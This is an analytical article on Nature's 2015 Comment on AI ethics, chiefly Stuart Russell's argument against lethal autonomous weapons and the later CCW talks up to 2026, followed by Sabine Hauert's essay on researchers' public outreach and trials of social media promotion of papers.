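# Nature's 2015 Comment "Ethics of artificial intelligence" and Stuart Russell's case against autonomous weapons

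## The 2015 Comment and the terms it uses

"Ethics of artificial intelligence" (full title *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence*) is a four-page article about the risks of intelligent machines and what researchers should do about them. Nature published it online on 27 May 2015 and in print the next day (volume 521, pages 415–418). It ran as a Comment, the journal's heading for opinion by specialists. Four researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics each wrote an essay of about a page.

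Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, asked AI and robotics researchers to take a position on weapons that choose and attack people by themselves, and made clear that he opposed them. Sabine Hauert, lecturer in robotics at the University of Bristol, wanted researchers to speak to the press and the public instead of retreating from hyped headlines. Russ Altman, professor of bioengineering, genetics, medicine and computer science at Stanford, warned that medical AI could deepen inequalities unless its benefits reach all patients. Manuela Veloso, professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, described robots that ask people for help with tasks they cannot do alone, and proposed that people and robots learn to live together this way.

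Library databases list the Comment as one paper with four authors, which is a little misleading because each essay has its own byline. In the Comment, Hauert, Altman and Veloso do not endorse Russell's view of weapons.

### AI in May 2015

Nature devoted much of that issue to the subject. The cover (Nature, 2015) showed a robot that can learn within minutes to keep walking after being damaged, and advertised an "Insight" supplement of review articles on machine intelligence. One of those reviews, "Deep learning" by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, describes neural networks with many layers and became one of the most cited papers in the field.

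The public was nervous about AI at the time. In October 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk called it "our biggest existential threat". Later that year the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete with a thinking machine. Electronics360's *Robots and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* likened his remark to a line from *The Terminator*. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. The letter was mild in tone, but much of the press reported it as a prophecy of doom.

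In February 2013, Russell (2022) recalls, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch sent him a puzzling email asking him to support a ban on "killer robots". He had by then spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty. In April 2015 he addressed diplomats at the Palais des Nations in Geneva, where states were discussing autonomous weapons. A correspondent for The New Atlantis (2015), himself a campaigner for a ban, found the technical session with Russell a great improvement on the previous year's expert presentations, which he had thought poor. Russell's essay calls this the third major meeting on the subject. Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* counts two expert meetings by that summer, which is the usual count (May 2014 and April 2015). The difference does not affect his case.

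Russell's essay relies on two examples to show what AI could do at the time: self-driving cars and DQN, a game-playing program from the London company DeepMind. Google's cars were then driving on public roads with a person ready to take over. DQN learned to play old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, without being told what an alien or a bullet was. The name stands for "deep Q-network", and Q is the total future score expected from a particular joystick move on a particular screen. A neural network estimates Q for every possible move, and the program usually picks the move with the highest estimate. Training then compares the estimate with the points the move earned plus a slightly discounted version of the best estimate for the next screen, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. Repeating this over millions of frames produces skilled play.

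"If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell said in an interview that spring (World Economic Forum, *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert*, 2015). According to the interview's introduction, the program beat humans within hours. DeepMind reported more modest results in its own paper. The program reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score in 29 of 49 games, after the equivalent of about 38 days of play on each.

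In 2015, no AI system could hold a general conversation or write a working program from a description. When Russell claimed that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades", he was talking about combining that year's cameras, navigation and game-playing networks.

### Autonomous weapons, drones and cruise missiles

Russell defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention, and calls it lethal when the targets include humans. His definition was close to one the US Department of Defense had used since 2012. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) still uses nearly the same wording, adding only that human intervention stops once somebody has switched the weapon on.

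The addition is useful because a person always launches the weapon, and what matters is who picks the target afterwards. A person picks the target of a remotely piloted drone. "There's a human who is steering it and looking through its camera," Russell explained on American public radio that July, in WJCT's *Tech Experts Warn Of Artificial Intelligence Arms Race In Open Letter* (2015). The drone may be thousands of kilometres from its pilot and may hold its own altitude, but it is still not an autonomous weapon. Neither is a cruise missile, which flies itself for hours but towards a target that somebody chose before launch. Russell's example of an autonomous weapon is an armed quadcopter, a small four-rotor helicopter, sent into a city to find enemy fighters and kill them. Its operators choose the city and the kind of target, but the machine chooses which person to attack.

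The definition therefore depends on which decision the machine makes, not on how intelligent it is. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles counts as autonomous, but not as lethal in Russell's sense, because its targets are missiles. A munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it is harder to classify. It selects its own target, and although that target is a machine, the attack also kills the crew. Disputes over whether lethal autonomous weapons "already exist" are often about cases like this one.

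### The Convention and "meaningful human control"

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. The main text provides a framework, and the prohibitions and restrictions are in protocols, each covering a class of weapon, that states accept separately. Russell saw a hopeful precedent in the 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons before armies had begun to use them.

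The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A state that wants something weaker than a treaty can therefore stop one without allies. By Russell's account, the United States wanted something weaker in 2021, when it called for a "non-binding code of conduct". Campaigners tend to undersell one advantage of consensus, which is that any proposal that passes has the agreement of the countries that build the weapons.

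Campaigners began asking in 2013 for "meaningful human control" over attacks. Russell reported in his essay that almost all CCW parties agreed on the need for it, but nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant, and there is still no agreed definition. On a strict reading, a person must approve each strike, knowing what the target is and having time to refuse. On a loose one, a commander need only set the area, the hours and the type of target, and be able to call the weapon back. Even the strict reading doesn't ensure human judgment, since an operator who confirms a machine's suggestion every few seconds is formally in control but may not be judging the targets at all. The vagueness probably helps explain the phrase's popularity, since states with opposite policies can all endorse it.

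### The law of attack, and Russell's summary of it

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, including whom and what an armed force may attack. It has no special rules for autonomy, as Russell noted, but it covers attacks with any weapon, including new ones. He named three tests that every attack must pass, and the example of the quadcopter in the city shows what a machine would have to do to pass each one.

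- **Military necessity.** The attack must serve to weaken the enemy's forces. Killing a man who has already surrendered fails.
- **Distinction**, which Russell calls discrimination. The attacker must tell fighters from civilians and aim only at fighters. The letter that Russell received in 2013 raised the possibility of a robot firing on children with toy guns.
- **Proportionality.** The harm to civilians that the attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. This is a judgement made beforehand, on what the attacker could know, and the law supplies no rate of exchange between bystanders and, say, an enemy commander.

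Russell credits necessity, distinction and proportionality to "the 1949 Geneva Convention", which is wrong, or at best loose. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 mainly protect people who are in the enemy's power or can no longer fight, such as the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners and civilians under occupation. The rules on how to conduct an attack developed in separate treaties, from St Petersburg in 1868 and The Hague in 1899 and 1907. The 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I, brought the two sets of rules together. It sets out distinction in Articles 48 and 51, and proportionality in Articles 51 and 57. Necessity is older and more diffuse. Its nearest equivalent in the Protocol is Article 52, which limits attacks on objects to those whose destruction offers a definite military advantage.

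He also mentions the Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it, and dates it to 1977. According to *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (2010), it first appeared in the preamble to the second Hague Convention of 1899, where the signatories declared that in cases their rules did not cover, people remained under the protection of "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience." The clause also appears in the 1949 Conventions, in the article on withdrawal published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under that article, a state that leaves a Convention still has obligations to its enemies under those same principles. The drafters of 1977 moved the clause into the first article of Protocol I and wrote "principles of humanity", the wording Russell quotes, which may be where his date comes from.

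The dates hardly damage Russell's argument that the tests call for judgements the AI of 2015 could not make. His argument depends on the tests being binding, and distinction and proportionality are customary law, which binds even states that have not joined a treaty. This matters because Russell names the United States, Britain and Israel as leaders in the technology. Nearly every state belongs to the 1949 Conventions, but the United States signed Protocol I without ratifying it, and Israel never signed. If the tests existed only in the Protocol, he would be holding these two governments to a treaty they had declined. The United States accepts both tests as customary law.

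Russell's more serious mistake is his claim that the Martens Clause bans weapons that violate the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause contains no such ban. It keeps those principles in force in cases that treaties don't cover, and lawyers disagree about whether the principles alone can outlaw a weapon. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with fast-changing military technology, but did not find nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Campaigners can fairly use the clause to argue that states should prohibit autonomous weapons, but it is much weaker support for the view that states already have.

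### Reception

Newspapers covered only Russell's essay out of the four. Live Science's *Killer Robots Need Regulation, Expert Warns*, published on 27 May, included an interview with Russell and repeated his "1949 Geneva Convention" unchecked. Griffin (2015), *Robots will 'become lethal' and leave us 'absolutely defenceless', leading professor warns*, in The Independent, opened with a picture of the Terminator and had a caption that put killing machines 20 to 30 years away, though Russell had written "years, not decades". The Irish Examiner's *Drones will leave humans ‘utterly defenceless’* stayed closer to his text. None of these three articles mentions the other three essayists, Hauert, Altman and Veloso.

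Most of the errors overstated Russell's claims. He had repeated a description of autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, "after gunpowder and nuclear arms". City AM's *Humans will be at the mercy of US killer robots* called them a revolution even more dangerous than those two. The NZ Herald reported him as claiming that American military research could breach the Geneva Convention, although the three tests apply to attacks, not research. Hauert complained about this kind of coverage in an essay about a page later in the same Nature Comment.

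Researchers' own outlets were calmer. In *AI Ethics in Nature*, posted on the Future of Life Institute's website on 6 June, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015), a founder of the institute, welcomed "four interesting perspectives" and singled out Russell's article and podcast. Robohub, a robotics site that Hauert had co-founded, carried a short neutral notice, *Robotics* (Hamacher, 2015). Bengio, whose review was in the same issue, told Live Science that week that American AI scientists would find it very hard to take the stand Russell wanted, because US funding of "pretty much all AI research is military". He overstated the military share, since the civilian National Science Foundation also funded a good deal of AI research, but the difficulty was real.

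Nature seems to have printed no letter in reply to the Comment. The closest it came was a book review that October by the roboticist Ken Goldberg, which Robohub reposted as *Countering singularity sensationalism* (2015). Goldberg compared fear of superhuman machines to old racist panics about immigrant labour, and named Russell among those who had warned of such machines. But he was criticising a 2014 newspaper article about machines surpassing human abilities, which the weapons discussed in the Comment don't need to do.

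Russell's essay circulated most widely through an open letter of July 2015, signed by more than a thousand AI and robotics researchers. The letter opened with his sentences almost word for word, as a comparison with the extract in Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015) shows.

The Comment has a respectable but unexceptional 138 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, according to the University of Bristol's record. Bristol files the whole article under the title of Hauert's essay, but the count covers all four essays, so it doesn't show how many scholars cited Russell on weapons and how many cited Altman on medicine. For a European project on the ethics of new technology, Bavitz and Holland (2019), in *Ethics and Governance of AI and Robotics*, listed nineteen American academic articles on AI and put the Comment first among the seven they judged most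 relevant. They chose it for the journal's prominence and the range of fields its authors came from, and entered "N/A" for its research question.

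## Russell's case against lethal autonomous weapons

Russell's essay opens with a claim about engineering and ends with one about mass killing. The argument between them runs like this.

1. The parts of an autonomous weapon already exist. Robots in 2015 could fly, see, map a neighbourhood and make tactical choices, and somebody only had to combine these abilities.
2. Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, hint at how armies plan to use the combination. Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA) was to get small rotorcraft flying unaided at speed through cities and buildings. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was to let teams of aircraft carry out every step of a strike while the enemy jammed their radio links.
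3. Current AI cannot make the judgements that the law of war demands.
4. Physics will limit the weapons more than AI will. A smaller flying robot has less range, but it is more agile and harder to hit.
5. The likely endpoint is therefore small machines in the millions, against which people would be "utterly defenceless".

AI can be too crude to obey the law and still hardly limit what the weapons can do, because hitting people is much easier than judging which of them the law allows a weapon to hit. Russell gave rough figures for this in June 2023, in evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). He said that a self-driving car needs "eight 9s of reliability", or getting things right 99.999999% of the time, while a weapon typically has one nine, or 90%.

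Russell's conclusion depends only on his claims about physics and numbers. If small armed robots are cheap, work most of the time and are hard to counter, the endpoint is a danger whatever DARPA was planning. The legal failings are a good reason not to use the weapons of 2015, but they matter less as AI improves. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people would be "utterly defenceless". Russell considered how hard the robots would be to target, but not other defences. Nets, walls and closed doors also stop an agile robot, and both armies in Ukraine now hang netting over supply roads for this reason. A crowd in an unprepared city is much more exposed, and Russell later made that case central to his argument.

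### From targeting errors to mass destruction

By 2022, Russell had come to think that the campaign's focus on accidental targeting was "a strategic mistake" (*Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Issues in Science and Technology). An army can answer a complaint about accuracy by promising more accurate weapons. He also doubted that appeals to morality and honour would sway governments that distrust each other on both counts, so he looked for an argument based on their own interests.

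The argument Russell settled on starts from the definition of autonomous weapons. If nobody has to supervise each weapon, a small group can launch as many as it can afford, which isn't true of rifles or piloted drones. The result would be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". A swarm could pick out victims by sex, age or ethnicity and leave the buildings standing. An attack could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any line as clear as the first use of a nuclear bomb. Russell had already called the technology's endpoint the overriding concern in the 2015 essay, where he also discussed the legal tests. By 2023 he was telling the House of Lords that this was "not an ethical issue" but plain common sense, like not selling nuclear weapons in Tesco's.

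Russell's best-known image is of a million lethal quadcopters in one shipping container, each smaller than a tin of shoe polish. By volume, they would just fit. A 40-foot container has about 67 cubic metres of space, which leaves 67 cubic centimetres per device. That is a cube about four centimetres on a side, or roughly a small tin of polish, with no room for packing. The number falls quickly as the devices grow. If every dimension doubled, the container would hold 125,000. If each device were as wide as a dinner plate and ten centimetres tall, it would hold about nine thousand. This calculation doesn't cover whether something so small could fly far enough, recognise a person and kill, and Russell calls the scenario speculative.

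Russell argues that even a powerful country has reason to give up autonomous weapons, because it wouldn't be the only owner. He calls the opposite assumption the "sole ownership fallacy", and finds it in every claim that these weapons keep "our soldiers" out of harm's way, since they do so only until the other side has them. He told the Lords committee that the weapons might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, and spread like the Kalashnikov rifle, of which some 100 million are outside government hands. The price is a guess, and it is low for a weapon that has to fly and sense its surroundings.

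Russell often compares autonomous weapons with biological weapons. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and available to everyone. His successor, Nixon, renounced them in 1969, convinced that they would make the United States less safe. The parallel supports Russell's view that a superpower can give up a class of weapon out of self-interest. But Nixon gave up something his generals had little use for, whereas drones win battles. The Soviet Union also signed the resulting treaty and then ran a huge secret programme in breach of it.

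### Objections to a ban

Russell thinks the most serious argument for autonomous weapons is that they could spare civilians. The roboticist Ron Arkin made this argument in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, published in IEEE Spectrum. Soldiers commit atrocities partly out of vengefulness, frustration and inexperience, and Arkin argued that engineers can build robots without such emotions. A robot also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure of a target. If such machines come to obey the law of war better than people do, there may be a moral duty to use them. Arkin did not think the machines were ready, and he thought campaigners would do better to ask for a moratorium than a ban.

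The journalist Evan Ackerman was more confident, in an article that Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes at length. He wrote that existing sensors could tell whether a target has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it. But they might well mistake a child with a toy gun for someone holding and pointing a real one. In Geneva, the American and British delegations also generally argue that the technology would protect civilians, saying that automated target identification improves "speed, precision, and accuracy".

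Russell replies that all this assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. If the new weapons halved civilian deaths per attack but armies attacked three times as often, total civilian deaths would rise by half. The logic is sound, but it depends on a forecast about use that nobody can check yet. He also doubts that the weapons would stay accurate against an enemy trying to fool them. Researchers have marked a plastic turtle so that image-recognition software takes it for a rifle, and an army that knew its enemy's software could print patterns on a tank to make it register as an ostrich. Decoys fool people as well, so Arkin's comparison between human and machine remains open. Arkin's argument works best for a disciplined army that wants to obey the law, but Russell is mostly worried about everyone else who might use these weapons.

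Another objection is that nobody can define what a ban would cover. In 2016 Michael Fallon, then Britain's defence secretary, told AI researchers who wanted a ban that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Russell blamed Britain's own definition. Unlike the UN and the United States, Britain used "autonomous" only for machines that can grasp "higher-level intent" and called most of the others "automated". Under that definition, Britain could promise never to build autonomous weapons without having to give anything up.

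Verification is harder. The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, asked how an inspector could recognise an autonomous weapon if it differs from a piloted one by "just lines and lines of code". Russell agreed that checking code would be very difficult, because the owner could reprogram everything once the inspectors left. He proposed limits on piloted weapons instead. Manufacturers would have to keep the onboard computer physically separate from the circuits that fire the weapon, so that new software alone could not make the weapon autonomous. The number of weapons would also have to match the number of piloting stations.

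Both are attractive because an inspector could check them. But a government could still rebuild its weapons during a war, when it would be most tempted to. Separation is also less effective for a drone that crashes into its target, because the computer steering the drone is already aiming the weapon.

The United States, Britain and Israel told the 2015 meeting that their own legal reviews of new weapons made a treaty unnecessary. Russell told the Lords that, by that reasoning, the world needs no new arms control treaties at all, because the law already forbids any weapon that cannot comply with it. He also called Britain's policy "military suicide", because Britain was insisting on its enemies' freedom to build weapons it had itself renounced.

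Existing law does have some effect, though. A commander who bombs a wedding by mistake may have acted in good faith, while one who launches a weapon known to be unable to tell guests from fighters has chosen an indiscriminate attack. Russell said that worry about this had slowed development in the United States. But the law on attacks doesn't limit how many weapons a factory may make or who may buy them, and those limits are what matter if the danger is mass destruction.

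The last objection is that the software will spread anyway. Russell agrees that trying to contain the code is "probably futile", so he would ban the physical weapons instead. Isis fitted weapons to civilian drones, but he doubts that it could have set up a factory to make millions of them. A group with only a few drones gains little from autonomy anyway, because human pilots are still better. He would borrow methods from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has rules to stop civilian chemicals from ending up in weapons. This would be a good answer if mass production of small armed drones were still rare and easy to spot, but it is now neither. Ukraine alone reported making more than two million drones in 2024, most of them small and piloted, so a treaty would have to police factories that are already running.

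### A ban on small weapons only

One compromise would ban only small autonomous weapons, the kind that best fits Russell's argument. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. After some fruitless debate, they considered setting a minimum weight and explosive payload, below which the weapons would be illegal. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up exploding projectiles under 400 grams after a Russian engineer had invented a musket ball that burst inside the body. Russell says that ban still holds, at least approximately.

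A size limit would rule out swarms of tiny lethal weapons and let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thinks it would be better than nothing but "far from ideal". Governments would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill. Manufacturers would constantly push against the limit, and a black market would probably appear. He believes the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked partly because they are morally simple.

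The worry about the limit is practical and seems right, but the worry about principle fits badly with the rest of his later case. If the problem with these weapons is that they are cheap and come in millions, an autonomous submarine is hardly part of the problem, as he told the Lords. To reject the size limit, he has to rely on the moral argument that he had judged too weak to persuade governments.

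### How the forecasts turned out

FLA produced no weapon, at least none that DARPA has announced. According to DARPA's *Fast Lightweight Autonomy*, the programme aimed to develop drones small enough to fit through windows that could fly at up to 20 metres per second (45 mph) without GPS or a radio link. It finished its first flight tests in Florida in spring 2017, held another round in Georgia in June 2018, and is now complete. DARPA suggests using the technology to scan a building before soldiers enter, look for a downed pilot or find earthquake survivors. The same algorithms could steer an armed drone through a window, but FLA was weak evidence of a plan to build one.

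CODE was much closer to what Russell described. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* explains that most military drones need a pilot and a sensor operator at the controls all the time. The agency wanted to end that requirement. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) says the aircraft were to "find, track, identify, and engage targets".

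In the final demonstration, in the Arizona desert in February 2019, six real drones flew alongside up to 14 simulated ones. DARPA (2019) reported that they completed their objectives even without communications or GPS. Earlier drones reverted to their last programmed mission when they lost contact, but these could share information and respond to new targets. The US Navy took over the software, and in October 2020 General Atomics flew it on a jet-powered drone to support air-to-air targeting, according to the company's *GA-ASI Demonstrates Government-Supplied Code Autonomy Engine* (2020). CODE showed aircraft continuing a strike mission when they could not contact a person, but it did not show a machine choosing to kill anyone, because the targets in Arizona were virtual and a human commanded the team.

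Russell judged the timing of autonomous weapons better than most. In 2015 Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel peace laureates said the weapons could arrive in 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". In November 2017 the Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily told him that such weapons were at least 25 years away, although a Turkish company had revealed one, or something close to one, earlier that year.

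This was the Kargu, a drone that Russell describes as about the size of a dinner plate. Its successor, the Kargu-2, is the subject of the most famous claim that an autonomous weapon has already attacked people. A UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya made the claim in *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*. The panel wrote that during fighting near Tripoli in March 2020, retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones or by lethal autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2". ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

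Because of the "or", the sentence does not establish that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone while choosing its own targets. KPBS (2021) noted that the drone can also be flown manually and that the report never explicitly says these weapons killed anybody. In his 2022 retelling, Russell drops the "or" and adds the word "autonomously". He also says that attacking troops in full retreat broke the rule of military necessity. That claim is doubtful, because retreating soldiers who haven't surrendered are generally lawful targets.

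Turkey denies that the Kargu was ever autonomous. According to Russell, Turkey's ambassador told the Geneva meeting of May 2023 that the story was a slander and that nobody had ever claimed the weapon was autonomous. Russell had kept archived copies of the original advertisements, which offered autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition. The advertisements are good evidence that someone had made that claim. But advertisers exaggerate, and the advertisements can't show which mode anyone used in Libya.

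One would expect clearer evidence from Ukraine by now. When Russell discussed the war in 2023, he was talking about drones with human pilots. Jamming has since pushed both sides towards software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has already picked. Such a drone is still outside Russell's definition. A stronger candidate is the V2U, a Russian attack drone that Ukraine's military intelligence described in June 2025 as able to search for and select targets by itself. But that is Ukraine's account of what an enemy weapon can do, not a record of a particular attack. In November 2026 Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were deploying "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". She named no incident in the statement, which AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards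 'killer robots' pact* (2026), and "AI in the targeting cycle" could equally mean software that suggests targets to a person.

Small armed drones have arrived in the millions, as Russell predicted, but people still fly most of them. He acknowledged to the House of Lords that AI researchers were surprised by how slowly autonomous weapons were being introduced, since the Manhattan Project had solved a harder problem in about two years. He attributed the delay to legal caution and to difficulty recruiting, because the most talented AI researchers refuse to work on weapons that kill without a human decision and civilian companies pay far better.

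### The Geneva talks, 2015 to November 2026

Russell wrote in his essay that the CCW might produce a treaty within a few years, and that failure to do so would lead to an arms race. He recalls that his presentation that April made him "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British. The talks continued for years, and the 2021 round failed.

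On 23 October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the committees at the CCW's review conference, proposed negotiating a protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Six days later the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Britain, which Russell had counted among the opponents of a ban, was not among them.

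Not all of the 163 were asking for a ban or even a treaty, because an "instrument" can be voluntary. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of firm supporters midway through the review conference. The United States and Russia had said they preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On the last night, the consensus rule repeatedly weakened the text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposed "framework protocol" became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus,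 an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

On 21 November the parties therefore agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, without deciding what legal force it would have. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can merely regulate. Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, sees an empty process in which the United States or Russia can veto anything binding at the end. Both descriptions are accurate. Løvold blames the two countries equally in the headline, but in that account of the final hours, only Russia rejects proposed wording.

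Russell had expected since at least 2022 that the diplomacy would move to the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, or outside the UN altogether. He cites the nuclear test-ban treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after the consensus-based Conference on Disarmament had failed to, and the convention against landmines, which began with six campaigning organisations. But the test-ban treaty has still not entered into force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine convention. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could pass by a large majority while the countries best able to build the weapons stay out.

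## Hauert on speaking to the public, and the researchers' weapons campaign

Sabine Hauert's essay, which follows Russell's call for researchers to oppose autonomous weapons, asked them to talk to the public. Exaggerated headlines had annoyed some of her colleagues so much that they no longer spoke to journalists, and she thought their silence made the problem worse. Taxpayers, investors and policymakers were hearing mostly from people who predicted mass unemployment or an AI takeover, and she feared that misconceptions would influence laws and funding.

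Hauert had experienced this annoyance herself. In a longer version of the essay, which Robohub (2015) published that October, she recalls a good article about her simulations of nanoparticles that could treat cancer. But its title was "Hunting as a pack", and a colleague wrote to her at once, worried that readers would think of nanobots taking over the world.

Hauert gives no example of a law or a grant decision that went wrong because researchers kept quiet. It is plausible that their silence leads to bad decisions, but this is the least supported part of her argument. She also worries about laws to control "hypothetical technology", while Russell, earlier in the same Comment, asks for a treaty against weapons that nobody had yet assembled.

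### Training, credit and a common budget

Hauert named four hurdles to public outreach. Many researchers have never written a blog post or made a video. Outreach is one more job for people with no spare time. A following takes years to build, so the early work reaches almost nobody. The committees that decide on grants and tenure rarely give credit for outreach.

Robohub, the site she co-founded in 2012, was her answer to the first three. Its volunteers taught short courses at robotics conferences on how to post regularly without spending much time on it. They also filmed researchers at conferences explaining their work, which took each speaker less than five minutes. Professional writers helped with articles, but the researchers kept control of the result. Because the site relayed its contributors' posts, newcomers could reach its readers without first building their own audience. The site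 grew from 938 visitors in September 2012 to 80,772 in September 2015. Robohub was still publishing in November 2026, under a non-profit called the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence.

To address the fourth hurdle, Hauert wanted funders and institutes to value views, shares, comments and likes as well as citations. She also proposed that organisations with a stake in robotics and AI pool about 0.1% of their budgets for a common communications strategy. An organisation with 10 million dollars a year would contribute 10,000 dollars, which might pay for a workshop and a few short films. Ten such organisations together could employ one person. The European Commission had set aside about 700 million euros for robotics research from 2014 to 2020, and 0.1% of that is about 100,000 euros a year.

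The main obstacle to a common strategy is therefore the lack of a common message, not money. The stakeholders in 2015 included both arms manufacturers and Russell, and it is hard to see what message about autonomous weapons they could have funded together.

### JIBO and Sawyer

Hauert used two robots to show the value of attention. JIBO was a talking home robot from Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its crowdfunding campaign had raised more than 2.2 million dollars. Sawyer was a one-armed factory robot from Rodney Brooks's company, Rethink Robotics, and a video of it got more than 60,000 views in a month. Brooks's classic 1986 paper on the "subsumption architecture", which replaces a robot's central plan with layers of simple behaviours that can override one another, had received nearly 10,000 citations in about 30 years. Hauert asked whether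 the paper or the video had more impact on public discourse in 2015.

Both companies failed. JIBO's backers expected their robots by the end of 2015, but the first shipped in autumn 2017, at about 900 dollars. By then Amazon was selling a speaker that answered spoken questions for a fraction of the price. JIBO laid off most of its staff in 2018, and the following year owners heard their robots announce that the servers would soon shut down. Rethink closed in October 2018. A German group bought its technology and kept selling its Sawyer robot.

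This doesn't refute Hauert's point about public discourse, because a video can change what people think of robots even if hardly anyone buys one. But JIBO is an awkward example for an essay against hype, because its campaign raised money by getting people excited about a robot that took three more years to finish. View counts have a similar problem as a measure of impact, since they rise with excitement whether or not it is justified.

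### Does posting about research work?

Hauert did not promise researchers more citations if they used social media. If she could have, the problem of credit would be partly solved, because committees already count citations.

In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised test of whether their own tweets about new papers increased citations. The eleven life scientists, all with large Twitter followings, each took one journal. Ten times over, a coordinator picked five new papers from the journal at random, and the scientist tweeted about only one. In the five journals with daily figures, people downloaded the tweeted papers 3.9 times as often as the others on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after. The effect then faded. After three years the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in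 one database and 12% more in another, differences that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to settle the matter, since its 110 tweeted papers were a third of the number needed to confirm a 12% gain and a seventh of the number needed to confirm a 7% gain.

Hauert's third hurdle looks realistic. The average tweet sent 18 people to the paper, and the tweets came from accounts with about 15,000 followers each. In one list of 307 fisheries and aquatic scientists on Twitter, fewer than one in twenty had even 10,000 followers.

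Social media promotion did less for a neurosurgery journal. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, Vieli, Battilana and colleagues (2024) promoted a random half of 177 articles with one post each, and two years later found no gain in citations, website visits or downloads. Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025) checked again after four and a half years in *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?* The promoted articles averaged 12.8 citations and the others 16.5, a difference again within the range of chance, and visits were almost equal. Only the Altmetric score, a weighted count of mentions in the news, blogs and social media, clearly differed, at 5.2 for the promoted articles and 1.7 for the others. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* reports the same pattern in *TweetTheJournal*, a randomised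 trial with 162 articles. The promoted articles had a higher Altmetric score, but no more readers saved them in Mendeley, a program for organising references.

These trials are evidence against giving academic credit for shares. One post tripled a score that supposedly measures attention, but it didn't increase the number of people who opened the article. A committee that rewarded the score would be rewarding posting. Views are a better measure because someone at least has to open the page.

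More intensive promotion may have a larger effect. Branch and colleagues describe a headache journal that promoted 24 papers with press releases, graphics, videos and posts on several platforms, and ended up with 11 to 19% more citations, depending on the database. The effect may also be larger in AI, because its researchers use social media heavily to keep up with new work. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that regularly share new AI papers. They paired each shared paper with another from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by authors of similar standing. Papers that one account shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their pairs. For the other account, the medians were 31 and 12.

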